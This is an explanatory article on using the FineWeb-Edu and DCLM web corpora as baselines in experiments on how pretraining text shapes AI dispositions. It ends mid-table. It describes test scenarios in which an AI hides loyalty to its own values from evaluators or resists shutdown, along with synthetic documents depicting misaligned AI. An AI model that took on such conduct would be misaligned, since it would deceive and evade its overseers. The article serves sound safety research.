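# Using FineWeb-Edu and DCLM as baselines in experiments on how pretraining data shapes model dispositions

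## What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are, and why experiments start from them

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are two large, freely available collections of English web text for training language models. In 2024, Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, and a group of university and industry researchers released DCLM (DataComp for Language Models). Each team cleaned text from an archive of the public web, then used a small machine-learning classifier to discard about nine tenths of the cleaned text. Models trained on the remaining tenth did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

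AI safety researchers have since used these collections to study whether the text a model is trained on can make it more or less inclined to deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. The usual experiment compares two models that differ only in their training text. The control run uses an ordinary web collection, called the baseline corpus, and the other run uses the same collection after the researchers have added or removed some documents. The choice of baseline corpus matters even though both models share it, because it determines what there is to remove and what any added documents have to compete with.

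### Training stages and dispositions

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses most of the text and computing power. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more probable. Midtraining finishes this process on a smaller, more selective mixture of text. These two stages produce a base model, which can only continue a text. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers requests, through fine-tuning on example conversations and through reinforcement learning or similar methods that reward better answers over worse ones.

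In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They used 500 billion tokens of DCLM for pretraining and 50 billion tokens for midtraining. Half of the midtraining text was long documents from DCLM, and nearly all the rest came from ClimbMix, a separately curated mixture. The remaining billion tokens were multiple-choice questions, included to familiarise the models with the format of the tests. Post-training used 2.15 million conversations, then 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), like some other groups, call the middle stage "annealing" in *Deep Ignorance*, and note that "midtraining" is another common name.

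A disposition is a tendency to choose one kind of action over another, as distinct from a skill, such as arithmetic, or a piece of knowledge. Two models may understand a shutdown order equally well but differ in how often they obey it. Tice and colleagues measure dispositions with 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one labelled aligned and the other misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. In every scenario, the misaligned action would help with a wide range of goals. A model's misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which it picks the misaligned action.

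O'Brien and colleagues studied knowledge rather than dispositions. They removed documents on hazardous biology from the training text and tested whether the resulting models could still answer questions about it. The baseline corpus for such an experiment has to contain the relevant facts, and researchers can check that it does. A disposition experiment needs a corpus with the stories, arguments and examples of conduct from which a model might pick up a tendency. Nobody has a reliable list of these texts, so it is much harder to tell whether a corpus has enough of them.

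### The FineWeb-Edu pipeline

FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots running since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first built a broad parent collection, FineWeb, from 96 of these snapshots. They extracted the main text of each page from its HTML and used a blocklist of web addresses to drop adult sites. They kept only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English on a language detector, then applied older rules of thumb to remove repetitive and low-quality text. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

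The team then removed duplicates with MinHash, which reduces each page to a signature of 112 numbers computed from its five-word sequences. The numbers are split into 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For two pages with similarity *s*, the probability of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% for pages that are 75% similar and 98.8% for pages that are 85% similar.

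At first the team removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once. This left 4 trillion tokens, and test models hardly improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the researchers found that the tenth of the text they had kept was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. So they deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, including pages that recur from one snapshot to the next. They then cut FineWeb to 15 trillion tokens with a last set of rules, one of which dropped pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation.

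The educational filter is applied after these steps. The team drew 460,000 random pages from a single snapshot from early 2024 and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to score each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. Points are cumulative. A page earns the first point for containing some basic information relevant to an educational topic, even if it also contains advertising, the third for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. Penedo and colleagues aimed the prompt at school-level material to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

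A model of that size is too expensive to run over 15 trillion tokens, so the team trained a much smaller one to predict its scores. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression turns those numbers into a predicted score. The team fitted the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and held back the other 50,000 to test it. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept every page with a 3 or higher. On the held-back pages, this cut-off reached an F1 score of 82%, which measures only how well the classifier agrees with Llama. F1 combines the share of pages accepted by the classifier that Llama had also given a 3 or higher, and the share of pages given a 3 or higher by Llama that the classifier accepted.

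Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, and filtering by score cut it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The team's longer web report, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, gives the reduction as 92%. It also describes a looser release with a cut-off of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many. Experimenters can therefore test how much the filter's strictness matters by comparing three nested datasets, all cleaned in the same way.

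### The DCLM pipeline

Strictly speaking, DCLM is a testbed for comparing ways of selecting data. Its organisers hold the raw text, training recipe and tests constant, and participants compete only on how they select the data. Safety researchers usually use "DCLM" to mean DCLM-Baseline, the dataset the organisers built to show what the testbed could do.

DCLM's raw pool holds 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl snapshots taken before 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so DCLM contains almost none of the public discussion of chatbots that followed, and very little text that chatbots wrote. This matters for experiments on how text about AI affects a model. FineWeb includes later snapshots. Hugging Face counted phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", in each snapshot and found that their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023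 and rose steeply in recent snapshots.

DCLM cleaned the pool by reproducing the rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, which keep English pages and reject those with signs of junk, such as heavy repetition. It removed duplicates with a Bloom filter, a compact record of word sequences that have already occurred, and deleted any paragraph or page made up mostly of sequences already in the record.

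The decisive step is again a classifier, but of a different kind. It uses fastText, a simple and very fast program that classifies a document by the words and short phrases in it. The DCLM team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of cleaned web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly generated by GPT-4, and from highly rated posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The team then used the classifier to rank all the remaining pages by their resemblance to the good examples, and kept the top 10%. The result has about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the raw pool.

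So the two filters define quality somewhat differently. FineWeb-Edu selects pages that could be used in a classroom, and DCLM selects pages that read like a good answer to a question. Much of the writing that DCLM uses as its example of quality is the prose of an AI assistant, which might conceivably tilt a language model towards an assistant's manner before any post-training. We can't tell from the filter's design whether it does, because its makers judged the filter by other things.

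### What the builders optimised

Penedo and colleagues settled nearly every choice in their pipeline by training pairs of small models, with 1.71 billion parameters each, on differently processed text and comparing their average scores on eight benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. The benchmarks included MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects; ARC, which covers school science; and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They chose benchmarks on which different random samples of the same data gave similar results, scores improved steadily during training, and models this small scored above chance.

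Those requirements make sense for a measure of ability, but a measure of disposition may well fail them. There is no reason to expect a model's tendency to deceive, for example, to rise or fall steadily as it trains on more web text.

Hugging Face chose the cut-off of 3 by the same procedure, as the best compromise between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which improved with strict filtering, and others such as HellaSwag, which did not. In a longer comparison on 350 billion tokens, educational filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%, but slightly lowered the HellaSwag score. The DCLM team also compared benchmark results to choose their classifier, its training examples and the 10% cut-off. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 64% on MMLU, about level with Mistral-7B-v0.3 and slightly below Llama 3 8B, which used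 6.6 times as much compute to train.

A cut-off chosen through such comparisons depends on the size of the models compared. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with a filter that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. On cleaned text from DCLM's pool, the best share to keep rose from the top 3% to the top 10% as training compute increased. The fitted curve is *F* = 0.006 × *C*^0.14, where *F* is the percentage to keep and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, so ten times more compute multiplies the best share by about 1.4. On another pool, Nemotron-CC, the exponent was 0.25, and the best share at 10²³ operations was 30%, compared with 10% on DCLM's pool.

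Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens takes roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. At that amount of compute, the curve for DCLM's pool puts the best share to keep at about 8%. This is only a rough guide because the curve is for a different filter from DCLM's. Still, it suggests that the 10% cut-off is close to the best choice for benchmark scores at the scale of current disposition experiments. The same cut-off is unlikely to also be the best choice for studying dispositions.

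Neither team set out to influence how a model behaves. Hugging Face's researchers did block adult websites, and they later checked which words tend to accompany terms for gender, religion and age. They acknowledge that they evaluated their models only on academic benchmarks, without instruction tuning or alignment. Their measurements would not have detected it if the educational filter had made models markedly more honest or more manipulative. The filter could plausibly have some effect, because it changes the mix of subjects as well as the quality of the writing, favouring education and history at the expense of business, entertainment and travel.

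### Why small laboratories use them

Most groups outside the large companies have little choice but to start from these datasets, even though the filters were built for something else. Commercial developers treat the composition of their training data as a trade secret, and Penedo and colleagues point out that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, were released without their pretraining data. FineWeb-Edu has a permissive licence that mainly requires attribution. Hugging Face also published the processing code, Llama's scores, the classifier and the test models, so experimenters can run the classifier on a new document and see whether it would have been included.

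Compute is the other large consideration. Each model in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so a group can train only a handful, and those models must be able to follow a written scenario and choose between two answers. A small model reaches that point sooner on filtered text. A test model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset, needed about 300 billion. Both corpora are also large enough to avoid repeating documents. A run of 550 billion tokens uses less than half of FineWeb-Edu and about a seventh of DCLM.

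Sharing a starting point with other researchers also makes it possible to reuse their models. Tice and colleagues did not pretrain their own control model. They took one that O'Brien and colleagues had released and gave it their standard midtraining, which saved most of the compute of a full run. O'Brien's group had wanted a model that knew enough biology for them to measure the removal of that knowledge, so they trained only until it scored 50% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. They did not try to match the best models of similar size. A biology test therefore determined the length of the control run in a study of dispositions. This does not harm the comparison, because the treated models got the same amount of training.

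Two studies that name the same corpus may still have trained on somewhat different text. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* page lists an update to the data in July 2025, a year after the paper, and the company had already announced that it would keep adding new snapshots. O'Brien's group used a further deduplicated version of DCLM. The difference in text is likely to be largest for recent subjects such as AI. DCLM's makers offer it as a research baseline and advise against using it to train production models.

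### Two meanings of "unfiltered"

Papers in this field often call the control model "unfiltered". This may mean that nobody selected its training text for quality. More often it means that the text had already passed a quality filter, but nobody removed documents on the subject of the experiment. A quality filter, like those used for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, scores pages for general merit and keeps those above a threshold. A content filter removes documents about a chosen subject, regardless of their quality.

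O'Brien and colleagues use "unfiltered" in the second sense. They compare models trained on "the original unfiltered dataset", which is DCLM after deduplication, with models trained on filtered versions of it. Tice and colleagues reuse both the model and the label, and describe its training text as having "natural levels of discourse about AI systems and misalignment". *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a study of safety training during pretraining, avoids the word but has the same ambiguity. Its baseline model was trained on the "original" FineWeb-Edu, which is the 8% of FineWeb that the educational classifier kept. The DCLM team uses "unfiltered" for its raw pool of 240 trillion tokens, so the word now refers both to that pool and to the 1.6% of it that the team kept.

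Of every 1,000 pages that reach DCLM's classifier after cleaning and deduplication, the classifier rejects 900. The remaining 100 make up the corpus for the "unfiltered" model. Tice and colleagues then applied a content filter, a list of terms that flags text about AI and about malevolent non-human characters. It caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, or about nine of the 100 pages. The other 91 form the corpus for the "filtered" model, topped up with repeats to the original size. The models' names refer only to the content filter, although the classifier removed about 100 times as many pages.

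None of this invalidates the comparison between the two models, because their training data went through the same quality filter and the content filter is the only intended difference. On the larger of the two sets of scenarios, the unfiltered model had a misalignment rate of 45% and the filtered one 31%, which is good evidence that the nine pages in 100 had an effect. The word "natural" is harder to justify, because those pages are only the ones about AI that date from before 2023 and resemble a helpful answer closely enough to rank in the top tenth. If forum arguments, fan fiction and angry comment threads about AI mostly ranked lower, the experiment has not tested their effect, which could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

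## Building the control run

An experiment on training text measures the difference between two models, so its result depends on the control run as much as on the intervention. Let *Y*(*b*) stand for the misalignment rate of a model trained on the baseline corpus *b* by some fixed recipe. If researchers add a set of documents *d*, the effect they measure is

*Y*(*b* + *d*) − *Y*(*b*)

and if they remove a set of documents *r*, it is *Y*(*b* − *r*) − *Y*(*b*). The corpus *b* appears in both terms, but it doesn't cancel out. A thousand stories about trustworthy robots might change a model a good deal if the corpus has hardly any other text about robots, and not at all if it already has a million similar stories. An experiment can therefore estimate the effect of *d* on DCLM, or on FineWeb-Edu, but there is no single effect of *d* as such. In other words, the effect is baseline-conditional.

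To find out how much the corpus matters, researchers have to repeat the experiment on a second corpus, *c*, and subtract one effect from the other:

[*Y*(*b* + *d*) − *Y*(*b*)] − [*Y*(*c* + *d*) − *Y*(*c*)]

The difference between the intervention's effects on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM is the interaction between the intervention and the baseline corpus. If it is close to zero, the effect on one corpus is a good estimate of the effect on the other. Measuring it requires training four models instead of two, which doubles the training compute.

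### Two questions that need different controls

Researchers may want to know whether a kind of text influences a model's dispositions at all, or what effect it would have in a commercial developer's pretraining mixture. These questions call for different controls, though people often confuse them.

To test whether text about AI affects a model's dispositions at all, it helps to start from a corpus with as little of it as possible, because existing text may hide the effect of adding more. No developer would train on a web corpus that hardly mentions AI, but the corpus doesn't need to be realistic for this test, and it gives a sharp contrast. Tice and colleagues wanted their content filter partly to provide a "blank canvas" for added documents.

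If the goal is to find out what the text would do for a developer, the control should be the model the developer would otherwise have trained. It should use the developer's own mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text, followed by full post-training. Ordinary writing about AI stays in, because the developer would leave it in. An effect that is large in a stripped-down experiment might vanish here, either because the mixture already has plenty of similar text or because later training overrides the effect.

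DCLM falls somewhere between the two. It contains too much text about AI to be a neutral starting point, and its English web pages from before 2023 differ greatly from a current commercial mixture. An experiment that adds documents to DCLM therefore gives only partial evidence on either question.

### Four models compared

The study by Tice and colleagues is the most useful worked example, because it both removes text and adds it. The team compared four versions of its model:

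- The control trained on DCLM and then on the team's ordinary midtraining text.
- The "filtered" model trained on the same text after a content filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- The "misalignment upsampled" model trained on the control's text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that take a misaligned action.
- The "alignment upsampled" model trained on the control's text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that take an aligned action.

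The synthetic documents came to 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, or about 1% of each stage.

The content filter removes a document if it contains any term from a list of fictional villains such as Skynet, AI companies, AI safety organisations, and technical terms such as "large language models". It also removes a document that contains both a term for an intelligent entity ("robot", "autonomous system") and a term with a negative sense ("kills", "manipulates", "dangerous"). The team tuned the terms on 529 hand-labelled documents. The filter had to catch all 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data.

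The team based the added documents on its own test questions. For each of 2,671 scenarios, a group of language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the misaligned action and about as many in which it takes the aligned one. The documents are written as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film synopses. Each explains what the AI did and why it rejected the alternative. The full set has nearly 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens.

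These 2,671 scenarios are part of a test of 4,174. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from essays, blogs and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject. The team made no synthetic documents for the textbook scenarios, so they test whether an effect extends beyond situations covered in training. Every question begins by telling the model being tested that it is an AI. The team asked each question in eight formats, using four layouts with the two answers in both orders, and averaged the results.

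The table gives the misalignment rates of the base models, and of the same models after post-training when told "You are an AI assistant".

| Model | Article scenarios, base | Textbook scenarios, base | Article scenarios, post-trained | Textbook scenarios, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
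| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Aligned documents had by far the largest effect on the base model. They lowered the rate by 36 points on the article scenarios and by almost as much on the textbook scenarios. The model had therefore learned more than the right answers to particular questions, although the two sets of scenarios cover similar themes and a single model generated both.

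Adding misaligned documents raised the misalignment rate by 6 points on the article scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. The control had already been trained on DCLM's own pages about AI systems behaving badly, so the experiment measured only the effect of adding more. The control's rate was also close to 50%, the score a model would get by guessing. These results therefore don't show that such text hardly matters. A better test would add the misaligned documents to the filtered corpus, but Tice and colleagues report no misalignment rate for that combination.

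The control's 45% score may partly reflect a tendency to answer by position rather than its disposition. Each scenario appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%. All the models had some tendency to answer by position, and the control's was the strongest.

### The same models after post-training

All four models went through the same post-training. In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Tice and colleagues say this stage dampened the effects but did not remove them. That is a fair description of the effect of the aligned documents, which still lowered the rate from 41% to 12% on the article scenarios.

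The effect of removing AI text was less robust and varied with the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The effect was 10 points when the system prompt called the model an AI assistant, but only 4 points when it just explained how to answer the question.

After post-training, the effect of the misaligned documents was reversed. The model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, well below the control's 41%. The reversal seems to have begun before post-training, because this model's misalignment rate fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its training text had not changed. The team could not explain this drop and found no obvious error in its set-up.

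The team also trained a model with the misaligned documents added only in midtraining. Its rate after post-training was 47%, above the control's. The same kind of document thus made the finished assistant look better or worse than the control, depending on when the team added it. Researchers who report an effect should state the stage at which they tested the two models, as well as the corpus.

### A comparison that mixed two effects

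In an early draft of the study, released for comment in December 2025, the team added the misaligned documents to ordinary text, as in the later paper, but added the aligned documents to filtered text. They compared both models with the same control, which was trained on ordinary text. Misaligned documents appeared to raise the rate from 41% to 61%, and aligned documents appeared to lower it from 41% to 4%.

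The second comparison changes two things at once. If *b* is the ordinary corpus, *f* the filtered one and *a* the aligned documents, the measured difference is

*Y*(*f* + *a*) − *Y*(*b*) = [*Y*(*f* + *a*) − *Y*(*f*)] + [*Y*(*f*) − *Y*(*b*)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding aligned documents to filtered text, and the second is the effect of filtering. The 37-point fall was the sum of the two effects. The draft included a model trained on filtered text alone, so readers can separate them. But it had no model trained on ordinary text with aligned documents, the combination a developer would be most likely to use.

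The January 2026 paper includes the missing run, which readers had asked for. Both kinds of document are now added to unfiltered text, so the headline fall from 45% to 9% is due to the aligned documents alone. The extra model was needed to measure the effect of filtering, which was only a few points once the aligned documents were present, so the draft's main conclusion held.

The fall in the draft and the fall in the paper are not directly comparable, because the team also changed several other things. The draft used about 560,000 synthetic documents instead of 15 million, and only in midtraining. The team also revised the prompts to reduce answering by position, which may be why the control's rate went from 41% to 45%. If so, rewording the prompts changed the control's rate by almost as much as the misaligned documents changed the base model's rate in the final version.

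### Replacing the text that a filter removes

Removing text shortens the corpus, so a model trained on what remains would get less training than the control, and any difference between the two models might come from that. Researchers have tried several ways to correct for this, but each changes something besides the removed text.

Tice and colleagues filled the gap by drawing documents at random from the remaining text, allowing repeats. Like the control, the filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, but only 453.5 billion of them were distinct. If the draws were independent, about one remaining document in ten appeared twice, and about one in 200 appeared at least three times. This repetition was mild, and the filtered model did about as well as the control on tests of ability.

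Random replacement also changes the balance of subjects. A subject's share of the corpus rises by about a tenth if the filter spares it, and falls if the filter often catches it by accident. Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives in order to miss as few pages about AI as possible. Much of what the list removed was about science, software, ecology, or military and government affairs. The term "transformer", a type of neural network, is enough to remove a page by itself, so the filter presumably caught some pages about electrical equipment. The 14-point difference between the control and the filtered model is the effect of losing all this text. The pages about AI may well account for most of the difference, but the experiment doesn't show that.

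O'Brien and colleagues, who were removing hazardous biology from training data, dealt with this problem in some of their models. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a more careful classifier then cleared many of them. In midtraining, the team replaced the documents it removed with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the corpus roughly constant. A disposition experiment could likewise replace pages about murderous robots with pages about harmless ones. The comparison would then separate the effect of how the text portrays AI from the effect of how much text discusses it.

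### Masking the loss instead

Researchers can also leave the unwanted documents in place and stop the model from learning to predict them. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the tokens. If researchers mask the loss on a document, its tokens still pass through the model, but training doesn't adjust the model for errors in predicting them.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used this method for one of the comparison models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which mainly aimed to give a model an assistant's values from the start of pretraining. They took 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, the open training mixture behind the Olmo 3 models, and used an existing classifier to score each document's harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then selected every document that scored 3 or more, 27.6 billion tokens in total, and a random sample of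 harmless documents with the same number of tokens. The two sets together made up about a tenth of the documents.

Another language model inserted a short first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, into each selected document. Each comment follows a special marker that signals the assistant is speaking, and responds to the preceding text in light of a written 35-article constitution. The comments added about 0.55% to the training text. The team arranged the training so that predictions of the rest of the document did not depend on the comment, and the model therefore learned to predict the original text just as it would have without the insertion.

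The study compares five models at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. One model is a plain control. For the "filtered" model, the team masked the loss on every document scored as harmful. They trained the other three on the comments, one throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage, and one in both. All five then had the same post-training, on conversations written to match the assistant's new persona.

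Masking matches the two runs much more closely than replacement does. The control and the filtered model see the same batches in the same order, no document appears more often than it otherwise would, and no text on other subjects is added to replace what was removed. However, although both models process the same amount of text, the filtered model learns from 27.6 billion fewer tokens, or 5.5% of the total. A further run could check whether this matters by masking the sample of harmless documents instead, since it is the same size.

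Training software usually packs several documents into one window, the stretch of text that a model processes at a time. A masked document in a packed window can still influence the model, because it serves as context for predicting whatever follows. Minder and colleagues avoided this by giving each selected document its own window. Anyone who masks documents in ordinary packed text would need to stop the model from using them as context for later documents.

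Masking is also no better than the classifier that chooses the documents. Minder and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to check 975 documents that their classifier had given the highest score for harm. Its labels matched the classifier's for 2.7% of them, and it labelled 61% benign. Typical mistakes were spam, source code, safety data sheets and records of website ownership. The filtered model ranked values much as the control did, with learning and creativity first. Because so much of the flagged text was benign, this similarity is weak evidence about the influence of harmful text.

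In the same study, the effect of the comments depended on the baseline. At the smaller size, the comments made the model better at choosing actions that fit the constitution. Most of this improvement disappeared when the team kept the comments but masked the loss on the harmful documents around them. Apparently the model gained more from the comments when it was also learning to predict the text they were about. Researchers who tested the comments only on a corpus stripped of harmful text might have dismissed them as ineffective.

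Even in a design as careful as this, models given the same content can be trained differently. The model given comments only in the final stage was trained on exactly the same comments as the model given them from the start. But each commented document takes up a whole window, nearly half of it padding on average, so the final stage took 72,895 steps at the larger size, compared with about 25,000 for the control. The team uses the comparison between early and late exposure to argue that early exposure produces deeper values, but the two models also differ in the number and timing of their weight updates.

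### Data order, borrowed checkpoints and single runs

Two training runs on identical text can produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the documents are partly random. Suppose the misalignment rate varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of σ percentage points. The difference between one control run and one intervention run then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ, even if the intervention has no effect.

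We can use this to roughly judge the base models' results on the article scenarios. For an effect to be at least twice as large as the noise, σ must be below about 13 points for the 36-point effect of aligned documents, below 5 for the 14-point effect of filtering, and below about 2 for the 6-point effect of misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their runs, so they have no estimate of σ, but they cite other research in which training was surprisingly stable across seeds. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their results come from a single seed.

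The error bars in the study by Tice and colleagues are one or two points wide and show how much a model's score varies across the eight prompt formats. They could be just as narrow even if training the model again would produce a very different score.

The borrowed control adds to the uncertainty, because O'Brien's group pretrained it on a different cluster. Tice and colleagues trained the models with added documents themselves, with the web text in a new order, which they suspect may have caused some of the variation in their tests of ability. One possible sign of this is the scores after post-training on ARC Easy, a test of school science. The control got 85%, the model trained on ordinary text plus aligned documents got 74%, and the model trained on filtered text plus aligned documents got 84%. Either the aligned documents lowered the score only when the training data included other text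 about AI, which would be odd, or single runs can differ by around ten points on an individual test.

The December 2025 draft shows how easily such noise can look like a finding. It reported that further training on ordinary tasks moved models back towards the misalignment rates they had before post-training. In the final paper, the team repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, and the models kept roughly the rates they had at the end of post-training.

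Branching avoids much of this trouble. Researchers train one model through most of pretraining, save a checkpoint, and continue training from it with and without the intervention. The two resulting models then share the same initial weights, data order and chance effects from the earlier training. Tice and colleagues did this for the models that received synthetic documents only during midtraining, starting them from the control's checkpoint.

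Misaligned documents had a much clearer effect in this comparison, raising the base model's rate from 45% to 67% on the article scenarios and from 40% to 60% on the textbook ones. This is better evidence than the headline result's 6-point rise that such text can make a base model worse. Tice and colleagues attribute the larger effect to the later timing, which seems likely, though the closer control may also contribute. However, branching can't show what the same documents would do if the model were trained on them from the beginning.

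A branched run still needs a control that trains for just as long. In another variant, Tice and colleagues trained finished base models on a further billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining. The misalignment rate rose to 74% with misaligned documents and fell to 1% with aligned ones. The control had no extra training. A control trained on a billion tokens of repeated text would have been better, although extra training alone can hardly explain effects in opposite directions.

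### Matching the added documents

The added documents differ from the rest of the corpus in many ways besides the conduct they describe. They are synthetic, about AI, and focused on safety and deception, and any of these traits might affect a model's answers. To isolate the effect of the conduct, the control run needs placebo documents that match the added ones in style, length and source but lack the content being tested.

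OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) shows what can go wrong without them. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial reasoning models, after standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues and another on the same amount of the misaligned ones. A third copy, the control, skipped this step. All three then went through reasoning-focused post-training without any safety training.

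On the multiple-choice scenarios of Tice and colleagues, the models ranked as expected, with the one trained on aligned documents first, the control second and the one trained on misaligned documents last. On a broader set of chat tests, however, both of the models trained on these documents scored at least as well as the control on every test. On one benchmark, about difficult decisions about human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents. If OpenAI had trained only the control and the model with aligned documents, it would probably have concluded that stories of good conduct make a model behave better. The researchers suggest instead that training on documents about alignment of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model.

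Documents with the opposite message can therefore serve as a partial placebo. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the misaligned and aligned documents describe the same scenarios in the same range of formats, and differ mainly in what the AI does. The base model trained on the misaligned documents had a misalignment rate of 51%, compared with 9% for the one trained on the aligned documents. This 42-point gap is the cleanest evidence in the study that the described conduct matters, because the comparison doesn't rely on the borrowed control. Measuring how much each set of documents contributes to the gap would require a neutral version, such as documents that describe the AI's dilemma but stop before it makes a choice.

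Minder and colleagues trained something close to a neutral version at their smaller size. In one variant, they replaced the first-person comments with plain summaries of the preceding text, and in another they wrote the comments in the third person. Both variants scored close to the plain control on the test of choosing actions that fit the constitution, so the improvement from the original comments probably didn't come merely from the extra synthetic text. Both variants also made the model slightly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, so comparing only with the plain control would have somewhat overstated the effect of the first-person comments on that test.

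## Measuring what the baseline corpus has already lost

Before starting a control run, researchers can find out which kinds of text the quality filter has removed from the baseline corpus. If they plan to test the effect of stories about AI, for example, they should know how many such stories are left. The check requires a sample of web pages, a way to label them and some arithmetic, but no training.

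### Calculating retention rates

Researchers start with a random sample of pages from just before the quality filter, and a list of the kinds of text their hypothesis depends on. The list might include news about AI, fiction with AI characters, essays on AI safety and forum arguments. They label each page, then run the filter's classifier on the whole sample to see which pages pass. The retention rate *r* of a kind of text is the share of its pages that pass. If the kind made up a share *p* of the pages before filtering, its share afterwards is

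*p* · *r* / Σ(*p* · *r*)

where the sum covers every kind of text, including a row for everything else. The sum is also the filter's overall retention rate, so a kind of text becomes more common if its own rate is above that average and less common if it is below.

The table shows how this works for a filter that keeps about 10% of all pages. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of text | Share before | Retention rate | Share after |
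|---|---|---|---|
| News about AI | 0.60% | 8% | 0.48% |
| Technical explanations of AI | 0.40% | 30% | 1.20% |
| AI safety essays | 0.10% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Forum arguments about AI | 0.60% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Fiction about AI | 0.30% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All text about AI | 2.00% | 10% | 2.03% |
| Everything else | 98.00% | 10% | 97.97% |

The filter barely changed the total share of AI pages, but it changed what kinds of pages they are. Fiction fell from about one AI page in seven to one in 68, while technical explanations grew from a fifth of the AI pages to well over half. If pages of every kind are equally long, a training set of 500 billion tokens from the filtered corpus would contain about 150 million tokens of AI fiction, compared with 1.5 billion in a set of the same size from the unfiltered corpus.

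Rare kinds of text need large samples. The relative error of a count of *n* pages is roughly 1/√*n*, so estimating a share to within about 10% takes around 100 examples. At a share of 0.03%, that means sampling about 330,000 filtered pages. Labelling errors also matter more at this share. If a labeller mistakes one ordinary page in 1,000 for AI fiction, false examples will outnumber real ones by about three to one.

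A loose first screen reduces the number of pages that need close study. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) screened a million random web pages using GPT-4o with a prompt designed to catch anything remotely connected with harm, which left about 50,000 candidates. Here, a list of AI terms could serve as the first screen. A language model could then label the candidates, and people could check a sample of its labels.

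### What the two filters keep

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) made this kind of measurement for general subjects in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news articles, comment sections and creative writing, and had Llama models label a large sample of pages. They then trained small classifiers to imitate the labels of the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. Where that model was confident, the classifiers matched 93.5% of its topic labels and 91.8% of its format labels.

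The team labelled 200 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated web text from DCLM's pool. It ranked this text once with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and once with the DCLM classifier, and kept the top 29 billion tokens each time. Both filters kept 14.5% of the tokens, a somewhat higher rate than in the published corpora. Multiplying 14.5% by the ratio of a topic's share after filtering to its share before gives the retention rate for that topic.

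| Topic | Share before | Share after FineWeb-Edu filter | Share after DCLM filter | Retention, FineWeb-Edu filter | Retention, DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
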